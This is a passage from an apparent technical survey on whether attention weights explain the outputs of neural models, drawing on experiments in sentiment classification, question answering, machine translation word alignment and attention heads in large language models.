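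Suppose a model has to copy one of two names from a passage, Anna or Ben, and each name's vector supports only that name. If the weight on Anna is $\alpha$ and the weight on Ben is $1 - \alpha$, Anna leads by $\alpha - (1 - \alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$. The model answers "Anna" when $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and "Ben" when it is below, so swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes the answer.

The effect of changing the attention weights depends on whether the vectors agree, not on how many texts the model reads. If the two vectors in a review score +1.0 and −0.8, and the first has attention weight $\alpha$, the total is $1.8\alpha - 0.8$, and the label flips once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.44. If a passage names Anna twice and nobody else, the answer is the same however the model divides its attention between the two mentions. Long reviews probably resemble the first example more often, especially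 after a recurrent network has made the word vectors similar, while questions about a name resemble the second.

The weights can be an accurate description even when the label is stable. In the first example, the word with a weight of 0.9 supplied 0.9 of the total of 0.98, even though the label would have been the same without it.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, make a similar distinction. They give each word a polarity score, which measures how far it pushes the prediction towards positive or negative, and an attention score, which measures its overall significance. Bibal and colleagues report that these scores explain why predictions stay stable when the attention weights differ, and that the match between the two scores depends strongly on the training settings.

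Naim and Asher divide tasks differently. They expect attention to have an important causal effect in tasks that a feed-forward network could not solve from the initial word vectors alone. They give gender identification as an example of a task that doesn't seem to need attention, at least not in every layer. By this standard, classifying a sarcastic review would belong with translation, because the review's words are misleading when read one at a time.

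### Flattened and shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues measured how much performance their models lost when they replaced the learned attention weights. They either trained and ran the model with uniform weights, or trained it normally and made the weights uniform or shuffled them only when running it. The table gives results for one architecture per task. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for the two translation datasets at the bottom, which use BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations.

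| Dataset | Score with learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Shuffled in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
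| CNN (questions about news) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI (questions needing one fact) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Training with uniform weights lowered the single-text models' scores by about 0.5 points on average across the two architectures tested. (The paper's text gives a relative fall of 0.1%, which doesn't match its table.) Scores fell more when the weights changed only after training. On IMDB, uniform weights then raised the error rate by 6.3 points, from 9.3% to 15.6%. This sizeable loss suggests that the weights do matter, although the objection to changing weights without retraining applies here too.

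The paired-text losses follow largely from how these models are built, so they are less decisive than they look. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i^x$, and the second text affects this sum only through the weights. If every weight is $1/n$ for a text of $n$ words, the sum becomes a plain average of the first text's vectors, and the second text can no longer affect the output. On SNLI, where the model needs both sentences to judge whether one follows from the other, accuracy fell to 33.9%, which is chance for three labels. The other architecture tested started higher, at 78.1%, and fell to the same 33.9%.

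Making the attention weights uniform removes half the input in SNLI, but it only blurs the input to a review classifier, which still receives every word through the average. The SNLI result shows that the model needs its weights, but not that the heavily weighted words explain its answer. A fairer comparison would give the SNLI classifier another route to the second text, for instance by adding that text's final vector to the sum, and then make the weights uniform.

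*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* supports this distinction between a model needing attention and attention explaining its output. It examines classification tasks in which the label depends on one segment of the input, where an attention map should be especially useful. Even there, training sometimes produced models that were accurate but not interpretable. Bibal and colleagues also cite Grimsley and colleagues, who argue more generally that nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network. The SNLI models are an unusually clear example, since changing the attention weights also changes which texts the classifier can use.

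The translation results are better evidence. With uniform weights, the decoder still receives the whole source sentence, but as the same average at every step. A model trained this way could adapt to the uniform weights, yet it scored 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k, two thirds of the original score, presumably because it could no longer draw on different source words for different output words. On News Commentary the score fell by more than two thirds, though the original model was already weak.

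Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison between removing the item with the highest weight and removing a random one. The difference in effect was small in single-text tasks, even when the two weights were far apart, but substantial in paired-text and generation tasks. This comparison bears more directly on explanation than using uniform weights does, because it tests whether a particular highlighted item mattered.

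They describe this result as a correlation between attention and input importance, but it covers only the top item. When Jain and Wallace ranked all the words, agreement was no better on sentence pairs than on film reviews, and was worse on most question answering. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment that conflicts with the table above. Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on sentiment, sentence inference, question answering and paraphrase detection, and the outputs did not change much. The results may conflict because the models differed in how much information could bypass the weights. Still, shuffling the weights does not always change the output much, even when the task includes a second text.

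### Human ratings

Vashishth and colleagues then asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. The raters saw a mix of examples from two datasets, with 100 using learned weights and 100 using shuffled weights from each. They agreed closely with one another. The table gives the percentage of examples in each group.

| Prediction and top three words | IMDB, learned | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, learned | bAbI, shuffled |
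|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, words relevant | 79.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 9.5 |
| Correct, words not relevant | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Wrong, words relevant | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Wrong, words not relevant | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

The learned weights looked sensible on both tasks, highlighting relevant words in 84% of the IMDB examples and 98.5% of the bAbI examples. Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy only from 91% to 84% on IMDB, but from 98% to 24% on bAbI. Heat maps of film reviews therefore look plausible even though the label rarely depends on the weights.

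In 22% of the shuffled bAbI examples, the top three words were still relevant by chance. The model answered 43% of those examples correctly, compared with 19% when the top words were irrelevant. On IMDB, accuracy was no higher when the top words were relevant (79% against 85%). The groups are small, and the bAbI model was wrong more often than right even when the top words looked relevant. But the bAbI result links particular words to correct answers, which the uniform-weight test could not do.

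One of the IMDB examples is "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The highest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". Vashishth and colleagues take this as a sign of gating, because the attention layer selects words of either sentiment and the rest of the network determines how much each one counts. The weights are still informative as a list of words that may have affected the prediction.

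### Shuffling inside transformers

All these results come from recurrent networks. Vashishth and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on single and paired texts, trained a standard transformer to translate, and shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. They attribute this to self-attention computing a position's weights from that position's own vector as well as from the others, so the gating argument does not apply. BERT also reads a pair of texts as one sequence with a separator between them, so its attention formula is the same for one text as for two.

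This limits the claim about tasks to one design, a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. It also shows that a large drop after shuffling is weak evidence that the weights explain the output. Shuffling a transformer's attention weights scrambles the vectors that every later layer depends on, so we should expect a large drop on almost any task. BERT shows a large drop on sentiment classification, but tests that remove words from its input give little evidence that its attention explains its labels.

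In the translation model, changes to the first step of the decoder and to the cross-attention did the most damage. Vashishth and colleagues say these changes almost stop the flow of information from encoder to decoder. As with SNLI, the experiment shows what happens when a model loses most of its access to an input, but not that the source word with the highest weight produced a given translated word.

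### Classification and generation in the same language model

A review classifier and a translator differ in model as well as task. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly used encoder models for classification, not decoder-only language models.

Huang and Chan avoid the first problem by testing the same decoder-only models on both kinds of task. With IMDB and SST2, the models identify the sentiment of a single text. With BoolQ, a paired-text task, they answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. For generation, they answer questions about stories (TellMeWhy) or continue a Wikipedia biography from its first two sentences (WikiBio).

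Their test keeps or blanks out token vectors at random, according to the importance scores. To make every method keep the same amount of text, they raise the score $s_i$ of each of the $m$ input tokens to a power $a$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{a} = \pi$$

They then measure how far the altered input moves the model's probabilities for the next token. Let $D$ be this distance, and $D_0$ the distance when every input vector is blank. One half of the test keeps tokens with high scores, and the other half removes them:

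$$\text{keeping} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

The keeping score is high when the selected tokens nearly reproduce the original output, and the removal score is high when the output changes a lot without them. Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ and take the area under the resulting curve, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. For generated text, they repeat the measurement along the output and average the results.

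The test has two versions. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention for the altered input, so the change in output reflects both the loss of a token's content and the resulting changes in attention. With fixed routing, the model reuses the attention weights from the original input, so the change in output comes mainly from the missing content. Fixed routing might favour attention as an explanation, because the model has to keep using the weights being tested.

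The table gives the score for raw last-layer attention, then the score for random importance scores. The first two model columns in each half use fixed routing. The columns for the 70-billion-parameter Llama use the standard test, with dynamic routing.

| Dataset | Llama 8B, keeping | Mistral 7B, keeping | Llama 70B, keeping | Llama 8B, removal | Mistral 7B, removal | Llama 70B, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
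| IMDB | 0.649 / 0.582 | 0.612 / 0.584 | 0.735 / 0.707 | 0.348 / 0.309 | 0.404 / 0.356 | 0.211 / 0.182 |
| SST2 | 0.512 / 0.433 | 0.502 / 0.485 | 0.676 / 0.595 | 0.505 / 0.504 | 0.711 / 1.031 | 0.334 / 0.308 |
| BoolQ | 0.386 / 0.366 | 0.455 / 0.433 | 0.509 / 0.427 | 0.571 / 0.691 | 0.465 / 0.460 | 0.472 / 0.496 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.644 / 0.520 | 0.511 / 0.400 | 0.637 / 0.451 | 0.562 / 0.397 | 0.800 / 0.678 | 0.477 / 0.383 |
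| WikiBio | 0.653 / 0.506 | 0.629 / 0.480 | 0.537 / 0.369 | 0.593 / 0.428 | 0.667 / 0.485 | 0.585 / 0.514 |

By this measure, attention does better on generation than on classification. With fixed routing, it beat random scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on the two generation datasets in both models. On the three classification datasets, it led by at most 0.08 and was clearly behind in two cases. The larger Llama also had wider margins on generation in each half of the test. With dynamic routing, the smaller Llama showed the same pattern, but Mistral did not clearly show it.

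However, other methods also did better on generation than on classification. In the keeping test with fixed routing, plain gradients beat random scores on the smaller Llama by about 0.14 on both generation datasets, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 on classification. These margins are close to attention's. Part of the advantage on generation is therefore not specific to attention, and it seems easier on these datasets for any reasonable method to find tokens that matter more than random ones.

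The results are also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same metric and the same two smaller models, raw attention was below random scores on average in both halves of the test. Huang and Chan conclude from the fixed-routing results that some tokens with high attention have little effect on the output.

The BoolQ result in another test counts against the expectation that attention does better on paired texts. Huang and Chan deleted 5% of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest scores, and recorded how readily the label flipped. Last-layer attention was a better guide than gradients when the model judged an IMDB review, but a worse one when it answered a BoolQ question about a passage. For the smaller Llama, attention scored 0.257 on IMDB, well ahead of random scores (0.177) and gradients (0.168). On BoolQ, it scored 0.239, barely above random (0.229) and well below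 gradients (0.296). Mistral showed the same reversal.

### Blocking the path from options to passage

One possible reason for the BoolQ result is that the passage has its effect before the last layer, by changing the vectors of the question that follows it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found evidence of such an indirect path in multiple-choice questions about a passage. They tested 21 decoder-only models with up to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options, but 54.5% when the passage came last, about the same as with no passage.

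When the options come before the passage, a decoder-only model computes their vectors without any information from the passage, because it cannot attend to later positions. The final position can still attend to both, but it has to compare them in a single step.

To test this explanation, Ok and Lee returned to the better order and blocked attention from the options to the passage, leaving all other attention in place. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 60.9% on the science questions in SciQ, and from 39.1% to 30.5% on the logic questions in LogiQA, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

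The full 26.8 points is probably too high an estimate of how much this path matters. Putting the passage last also prevents the options from attending to it, but accuracy was 12 points higher with that order than with the attention blocked. Training had included prompts in many orders, but never with part of the attention missing, so the blocking itself may have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

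Two experiments in the other direction make the explanation more convincing. Ok and Lee put the passage last and replaced the option vectors in the middle and later layers with vectors from a run in which the passage came first, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which requires no change inside the model, raised it by 8.2 points.

A heat map used to explain an answer usually shows the attention weights from the final position. In the blocking experiment, accuracy collapsed even though that position could still attend directly to the passage. Much of the passage's influence must normally travel through the options, so a map from the final position may highlight an option but not the sentence that made it the right answer. A map from the options to the passage would be a better place to look, although the experiment blocks the whole passage at once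 and cannot show which of its sentences mattered.

The order of the prompt also affects free-form answers. Ok and Lee gave ten models one useful passage and four distracting ones. Placing the passages before the question instead of after it raised the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 15.1 points.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the architecture. The average gap between the two orders was 14.7 points in the decoder-only transformers, but only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder lets the options and the passage attend to each other in either order. FalconMamba-7B, which reads from left to right and has no attention weights, had a gap of 18.5 points.

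## Translation: word alignment, counterfactual weights and unused attention

Of the tasks in these comparisons, translation seems to be the one where attention weights best explain the output. The model computes new weights for every output word, and making them uniform lowered one translation model's BLEU score by a third. People can also mark which source word each translated word corresponds to, so researchers can check the weights against those marks.

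Attention began as a kind of alignment. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it in a recurrent translation model, and Li (2022) notes in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* that their paper uses the word "attention" only three times and "alignment" more than 20 times. Earlier translation systems relied on statistical aligners such as GIZA++, which use large collections of translated sentences to learn which words tend to go together. Attention learned similar links as a by-product of translating. In one English–French example, most of the links were reasonable, but the weights tied "said" about equally to its translation "dit" and to the full stop.

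Li also describes a test by Ghader and Monz of whether a recurrent model predicted a word better when its attention was closer to the human alignment. The relationship was strong for nouns and weaker for verbs, although the model translated verbs more accurately on average. The model seems to benefit from attending to more than the matching word when it translates a verb.

### Alignment error rate

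To turn attention weights into an alignment, researchers usually link each translated word to the source word with the highest weight. They then compare these links with a human reference, in which annotators have marked unambiguous links as sure and ambiguous ones as possible. If $A$ is the set of links from the model, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links (counting the sure ones among them), the alignment error rate is

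$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose a sentence has four sure links and one that is only possible. The model proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is wrong. Then $|A \cap S|$ is 3 and $|A \cap P|$ is 4, so the error rate is $1 - 7/9$, or about 22%.

The table gives error rates, in per cent, from three studies of German–English translation with six-layer transformers. The studies are *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), the one by Kobayashi and colleagues, and *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019). Fast_align is another statistical aligner.

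| Source of the alignment | Li and colleagues | Kobayashi and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, mean over layers | 74.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 54.0 | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Weights times vector lengths, best layer | – | 41.4 | – |
| Weights read one step later, best layer | – | 29.8 | – |
| Weights times lengths, one step later, best layer | – | 25.0 | – |
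| Effect of removing each source word | 42.8 | – | – |
| Attention head trained to align | – | – | 16.0 |
| Fast_align | 26.6 | 28.4 | – |
| GIZA++ | – | 21.0 | 18.9 |

Raw attention did badly in all three studies. In the first, the best layer had a slightly higher error rate than a baseline that only counts how often words occur together in the training sentences (53.0%). Garg and colleagues report a much lower error rate for their best layer, but they trained a single model to translate in both directions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even in their model, the first three layers had error rates of 90% or more.

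The models contained more information about alignment than their attention showed. A small aligner that Li and colleagues trained on the same transformer's internal vectors had an error rate of 39.3%. Some of that improvement came from the aligner's training links, which fast_align had produced. But on Chinese–English, with the same training links, the aligner's error rate fell from 54.5% for a one-layer translator to 38.9% for a six-layer one, so some of the information must have come from the translator.

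### Reading the weights one step later

The largest gain in the middle column comes from a change of timing. Suppose the decoder has just produced "a" and is about to produce "student". Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads in the early layers attend to "ein", the source of the word that has just entered the decoder, while later layers attend to "Schüler", the source of the word about to come out. A researcher can therefore align word $t_i$ in two ways. Let $\alpha_{i,j}$ be the weight on source word $j$ when the model predicts $t_i$. Then the two choices are

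$$\arg\max_j \alpha_{i,j} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\max_j \alpha_{i+1,j}$$

The second reads the weights after the model has received $t_i$ as input. Their norm-based analysis replaces $\alpha$ in either formula with $\|\alpha f(x_j)\|$, the length of the vector that source word $j$ adds, where $f(x_j)$ is the word's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. This mainly removes false links to the source's end-of-sentence token, which gets large weights but has a short vector. According to Li, a method that reads the weights one step later had reached 17.9% by 2020, slightly below GIZA++ at 18.7%.

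The later weights are worse as an explanation, though, because attention to "Schüler" after "student" has entered the decoder cannot have caused the model to choose "student". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) make this objection in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* and use the weights from the earlier step in their own analysis, despite the higher error rate. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) cites a similar distinction between an alignment model, which identifies words that translate each other, and attention, which helps to predict the next word.

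Another result from Kobayashi and colleagues fits this distinction. At the step that predicts the word, heads that contributed longer vectors tended to align worse (a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error rate), so the heads that contributed most were often not the ones that pointed to the matching source word. When the researchers read the weights one step later, the relationship reversed (−0.44). They did not explain the reversal.

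### Good alignments from the wrong place

Garg and colleagues trained a single head in the second-to-last layer to match word alignments, while the rest of the network learned to translate as usual. In their larger German–English experiment, the alignment error rate fell from 66.8% for the average of an ordinary model's heads in one layer to 17.5% for the trained head. Both models had a BLEU score of 33.1, so a model can apparently translate just as well without attention that resembles a human alignment.

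The 17.5% also comes from a second run of the decoder, in which the head has access to the whole translation, including the word it is aligning. In the first run, which chooses the words, that word and the later ones aren't available yet. A heat map from this head could help copy a hyperlink from a web page to the right words of its translation, one of the applications the paper mentions, but it wouldn't show how the model chose those words.

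The reference translation causes a further problem. To compare attention with human alignments, researchers make the model process a translation that a person wrote, even where the model would have chosen different words. Li and colleagues examined how much this matters for alignments based on removing source words. They compute the drop in the probability of output word $y_i$ when they blank out source word $x_j$:

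$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the translation so far, and $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source with a vector of zeros in place of word $j$. On Chinese–English reference translations, linking each translated word to the source word with the largest drop gave an error rate of 41.8%, worse than fast_align's 36.6%. People also annotated the model's own translations of 200 sentences, and on these the removal method's error rate was 20.4%, better than fast_align's 25.2%. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the sentences differ, but the change in order suggests that the choice of translations matters. A test on reference translations partly measures how a model behaves when it is forced to produce words it would not have generated, and the published error rates for attention come from such tests.

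### Changing the weights for one word

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how often a model would produce the same word if its attention weights were different, a test that doesn't require reference alignments. Their German–English model was a recurrent network with a single attention layer. They changed the weights for one output word at a time and kept the rest of the translation fixed, so that one changed word could not affect the next.

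They separated function words such as "the" and "is" (68% of the output) from content words (32%), and counted the end-of-sentence token as a function word. The table shows how often the model still produced the same word.

| Weights used for one output word | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different source word on top | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
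| Top source word removed, the rest rescaled | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the encoder's last vector | 20% | 2% |
| Only the top source word | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |

The first three changes are attempts to find counterfactual weights, which suggest a different explanation but lead to the same word. In one example, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when translating it as "accessible". It still produced "accessible" when the researchers removed all weight from that word and gave the most weight to its neighbour "alle" ("everyone").

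The totals of 68% and 21% are lower bounds because Moradi and colleagues tried only three alternative sets of weights for each word. If all three failed to produce the same word, another set might still have done so. The researchers conclude that attention is even less reliable than these figures suggest.

That conclusion is too strong. Uniform weights are hardly a rival explanation, because they don't favor a different source word and the original top word still gets as much weight as any other. The 2019 objections also apply, since Moradi and colleagues changed the weights without retraining the model, and an explanation can be right without being the only one.

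For content words, the lower half of the table is good evidence for attention as an explanation. The decoder still produced 83% of them when it received only the source vector with the highest weight, but 15% when it received everything except that vector. The top position was therefore usually both sufficient and necessary. This doesn't show that the source word at that position was responsible, because a recurrent encoder spreads information between neighbours. That may be why "alle" was an adequate substitute for "verfügbar".

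Function words depended less on any one position. The model can often guess them from the translation so far, but some content words are just as predictable. Among the content words that most often stayed the same when the weights changed were "course" (87%) and "thank" (83%), presumably from "of course" and "thank you", and "states" (73%). The function word "this" stayed the same only 42% of the time. How predictable a word is from the translation so far seems to matter more than its grammatical class.

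The model still produced the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases when its attention weights were changed. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to hidden units that track the length of the translation, which other researchers had found in recurrent models. They advise against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early.

Their experiment with all weights at zero complicates this account. The only output words that stayed the same were commas, so the model no longer ended its sentences where it had before. If the length-tracking units were sufficient, the end-of-sentence token should have stayed the same too. The decoder may need some information from the source before it can stop, but not from any particular word. Or the vector of zeros may have disrupted the decoder because it never received one in training.

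### Attention to the end of the sentence

Like the recurrent model, a transformer sometimes bases a word mainly on the translation so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that its cross-attention can show when this happens. They trained a six-layer German–English transformer and examined the alignment errors in its best layer. In 60.6% of the errors, a word attended to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop of the source. These were words with no direct translation, later pieces of words split into several tokens, and other words that should have been linked elsewhere.

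The end-of-sentence token is an attention sink, with a value vector of almost zero length in every head. If a head puts weight $w$ on it, only the remaining weight can bring in information from the source:

$$z = \sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \|z\| \le (1 - w)\, \max_j \|v_j\|$$

If $w$ is 0.9, the output can be at most a tenth as long as the longest value vector. The decoder adds the combined output of the heads to a vector that represents the translation so far. This step adds less from the source when the end-of-sentence token gets more weight.

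Their main example is a sentence from the European Parliament whose reference translation begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". When the model predicts "gentlemen", much of its attention goes to the end of the source sentence. An annotator would call that an error, since the German sentence contains a matching word. But "ladies and" makes "gentlemen" easy to guess, and the model relied heavily on those earlier words. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the alignment is implausible but faithful, because it looks wrong to a human but correctly indicates that little information came from the source at that step.

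To measure this reliance, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the vectors of the source words, then to those of the translation so far, and recorded how much the probability of the output word varied each time. In the same sentence, "by" depended mostly on the earlier words of the translation, above all on "begin", and "for" depended strongly on "thanking". The model splits the rare name "Burtone" into three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later pieces also depended on the ones before them.

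The token that serves this purpose can vary between training runs of the same model. In one of five runs from different random starting points, the final full stop had the near-zero value vector instead. Anyone who uses attention in this way has to check the particular model's value vectors first.

### Do the weights "largely explain" the output?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's full title, which says that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". If nearly all the weight in a layer falls on a token with a near-zero vector, it follows almost by arithmetic that the layer adds little from the source. But earlier layers may already have brought in source information, so one layer's weights can't show that the model as a whole ignored the source.

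Ferrando and Costa-jussà also use mainly that one sentence to show that attention matches reliance on the source. Their evidence from the whole test set is the share of errors and a count, by part of speech, of how often more than half the attention went to the final tokens. This happened for 49.1% of adpositions (words like "of" and "by"), 33.9% of particles, 24% of nouns, 9.4% of determiners (such as "the"), 6.8% of numbers and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs, the lowest share of all. They read this as a tendency for function words to skip the source, but the pattern is much less clear for function words in general than for adpositions, since determiners and auxiliary verbs are function words too.

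A direct test would remove the weight from the end-of-sentence token while the model is translating and see which output words change. The weights on the final tokens were set to zero, but to extract better alignments. This lowered the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the remaining token with the highest weight was often a sensible source word. Many errors remained that the final tokens don't account for.

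Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the translation so far matters, because they measured its effect over whole test sets without using attention. For each output word, they compared the largest drop in probability from removing one source word with the largest drop from removing one earlier output word. About 30% of words depended more on the translation so far. On German–English, the removal method had an alignment error rate of 65.2% for these words and 33.9% for the rest. Fast_align, which doesn't use the translation model, also did worse on these words (38.5% against 22.6%), so they are harder to align in any case, but its gap was only about half as large.

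In one example, a Chinese sentence is translated as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". The Chinese sentence has no article, so "a" should have no link to the source, but a method that must choose a source word links "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator". If the method can also choose earlier output words, it links "a" to "is" instead. Cross-attention can't make this link because it covers only the source. At best, a large weight on the end-of-sentence token indicates that the reason for an output word lies outside the source. A researcher then needs the decoder's self-attention, gradients or ablation to look for that reason.

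In translation, attention weights are most reliable for explaining content words that the model takes from the source, and for showing whether a layer uses the source at all. They explain the many function words poorly.

### Translation heads in language models

When a large language model translates, it uses the same self-attention for the source, the instruction and the translation so far. The choice of heads to examine therefore matters even more than in a dedicated translation model.

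*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several roles for the attention heads that matter in translation between Chinese and English. Source heads attend mostly to words in the source sentence. Indicator heads attend to the language names and colons in the prompt, while positional heads spread their attention evenly. A heat map averaged over all these heads would mix attention to the word being translated with attention to the instruction to translate it.

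Even carefully chosen heads can place only a small share of their attention on the source text. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, needed alignments from Gemma-4 E4B, an open language model, for a system that translates live speech. They scored every head by how often its most attended source token matched an alignment produced by another language model, and kept the best eight for each language pair. In a set of test prompts, only 17% of the attention went to the source, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt. The system therefore ignores attention outside the source and looks for the peak among the source tokens. That peak may give a good alignment, but its height is weak evidence of how much the model relied on the source.

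Which model supplies the alignments may not matter much. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a similar procedure to find heads that link output tokens to source tokens in another language. Taking the alignments from a different language model left 48 of the top 50 heads unchanged for Chinese and all 50 for English.

Researchers can also choose heads by their effect on the output, regardless of where the heads attend. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts with five example translations that were flawed in one of two ways. The translations were either correct but in a mixture of languages, or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. The researchers replaced one head's output on a flawed prompt with its average output on good prompts, and measured how far the probability of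 the correct next token recovered.

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same across 20 translation directions. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the instruction to preserve the meaning. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads for each function to a prompt with no instruction produced translations about as good as those from an explicit request.

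These heads are clearly important to translation, but their outputs are averages over many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of any particular one. They seem to provide information about what kind of task the model has. A head like this could be essential even if its attention weights contain no information about which source word led to which translated word. Lasnier and colleagues contrast these heads with others that Liu and others identified in 2026 by how well their attention aligns words. Removing the alignment heads also harmed translation, so they contribute to the translation as well as aligning words.

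### Pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence

The right translation sometimes depends on only one or two words of context. English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used such cases to test individual attention heads in four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model versions of a translation that differed in one word, and counted the model as correct if it assigned the highest probability to the right one.

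Their intervention forces a head to give a chosen share $C$ of its attention to the relevant words. Let $H_{ik}$ be the score for position $k$ before the softmax, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of relevant positions. The new score for each of these is

$$\tilde{H}_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{Y}|(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{Y}} \exp(H_{ik})\right)$$

After the softmax, the positions in $\mathcal{Y}$ together receive exactly a share $C$ of the attention, and the weights on the other positions keep their proportions to one another. Setting $C$ to 0.01 tests whether the model needs the attention on $\mathcal{Y}$, and setting it to 0.99 tests whether more of it would help.

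A full search would take thousands of runs, because there are many heads and several pairs of words to connect. Maka and colleagues therefore use gradients to choose which ones to try. Their loss is zero when the model prefers the right word, and otherwise it is the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; P(\text{wrong}) - P(\text{right})\big)$$

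The gradient of this loss with respect to an attention weight estimates whether a larger weight would help. To check the estimates, they compared the resulting ranking of combinations of head and word pair with the actual effect of setting $C$ to 0.99. Average precision, which is 1 when every helpful combination ranks above all the others, was between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven settings. With the usual training loss, which uses only the right word, it was below 0.04 in six of the seven. So an attribution method for translation seems to need a specific alternative to compare with, such as "er" instead of "sie".

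The amount of attention a head gave to the relevant words was a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, attended strongly from the translated pronoun to the original one. Increasing this attention did not significantly improve accuracy, and almost removing it did not significantly reduce accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that the head is redundant, because another head in the next layer attends to nearly the same place.

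If they are right, testing one head at a time can't show that the model ignores the attention. When two heads pass on the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Removing them together would be a better test. The result does show that the head with the sharpest heat map may make no difference when removed alone.

Changing the attention of other heads did affect the output. With one sentence of context, EuroLLM 1.7B was right on 83.1% of English–German pronouns. Forcing a particular head in a later layer to attend to the noun's translation raised this by 2.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning the head to do so raised it by 2.7 points, with almost no change in overall translation quality. Attention to the right word can therefore improve a translation, at least in some heads. For formality and word endings, however, the changes in accuracy were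 not statistically significant.

The gradients are also more reliable for choosing heads than for explaining a single translation. Maka and colleagues examined three heads closely and found that the gradient summed over the whole dataset changed steadily as they increased the attention. For individual sentences, the gradient rose and fell and sometimes changed sign, so the same head could appear to help or harm the translation of a given pronoun, depending on the head's existing level of attention.

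## Speech recognition and speech translation

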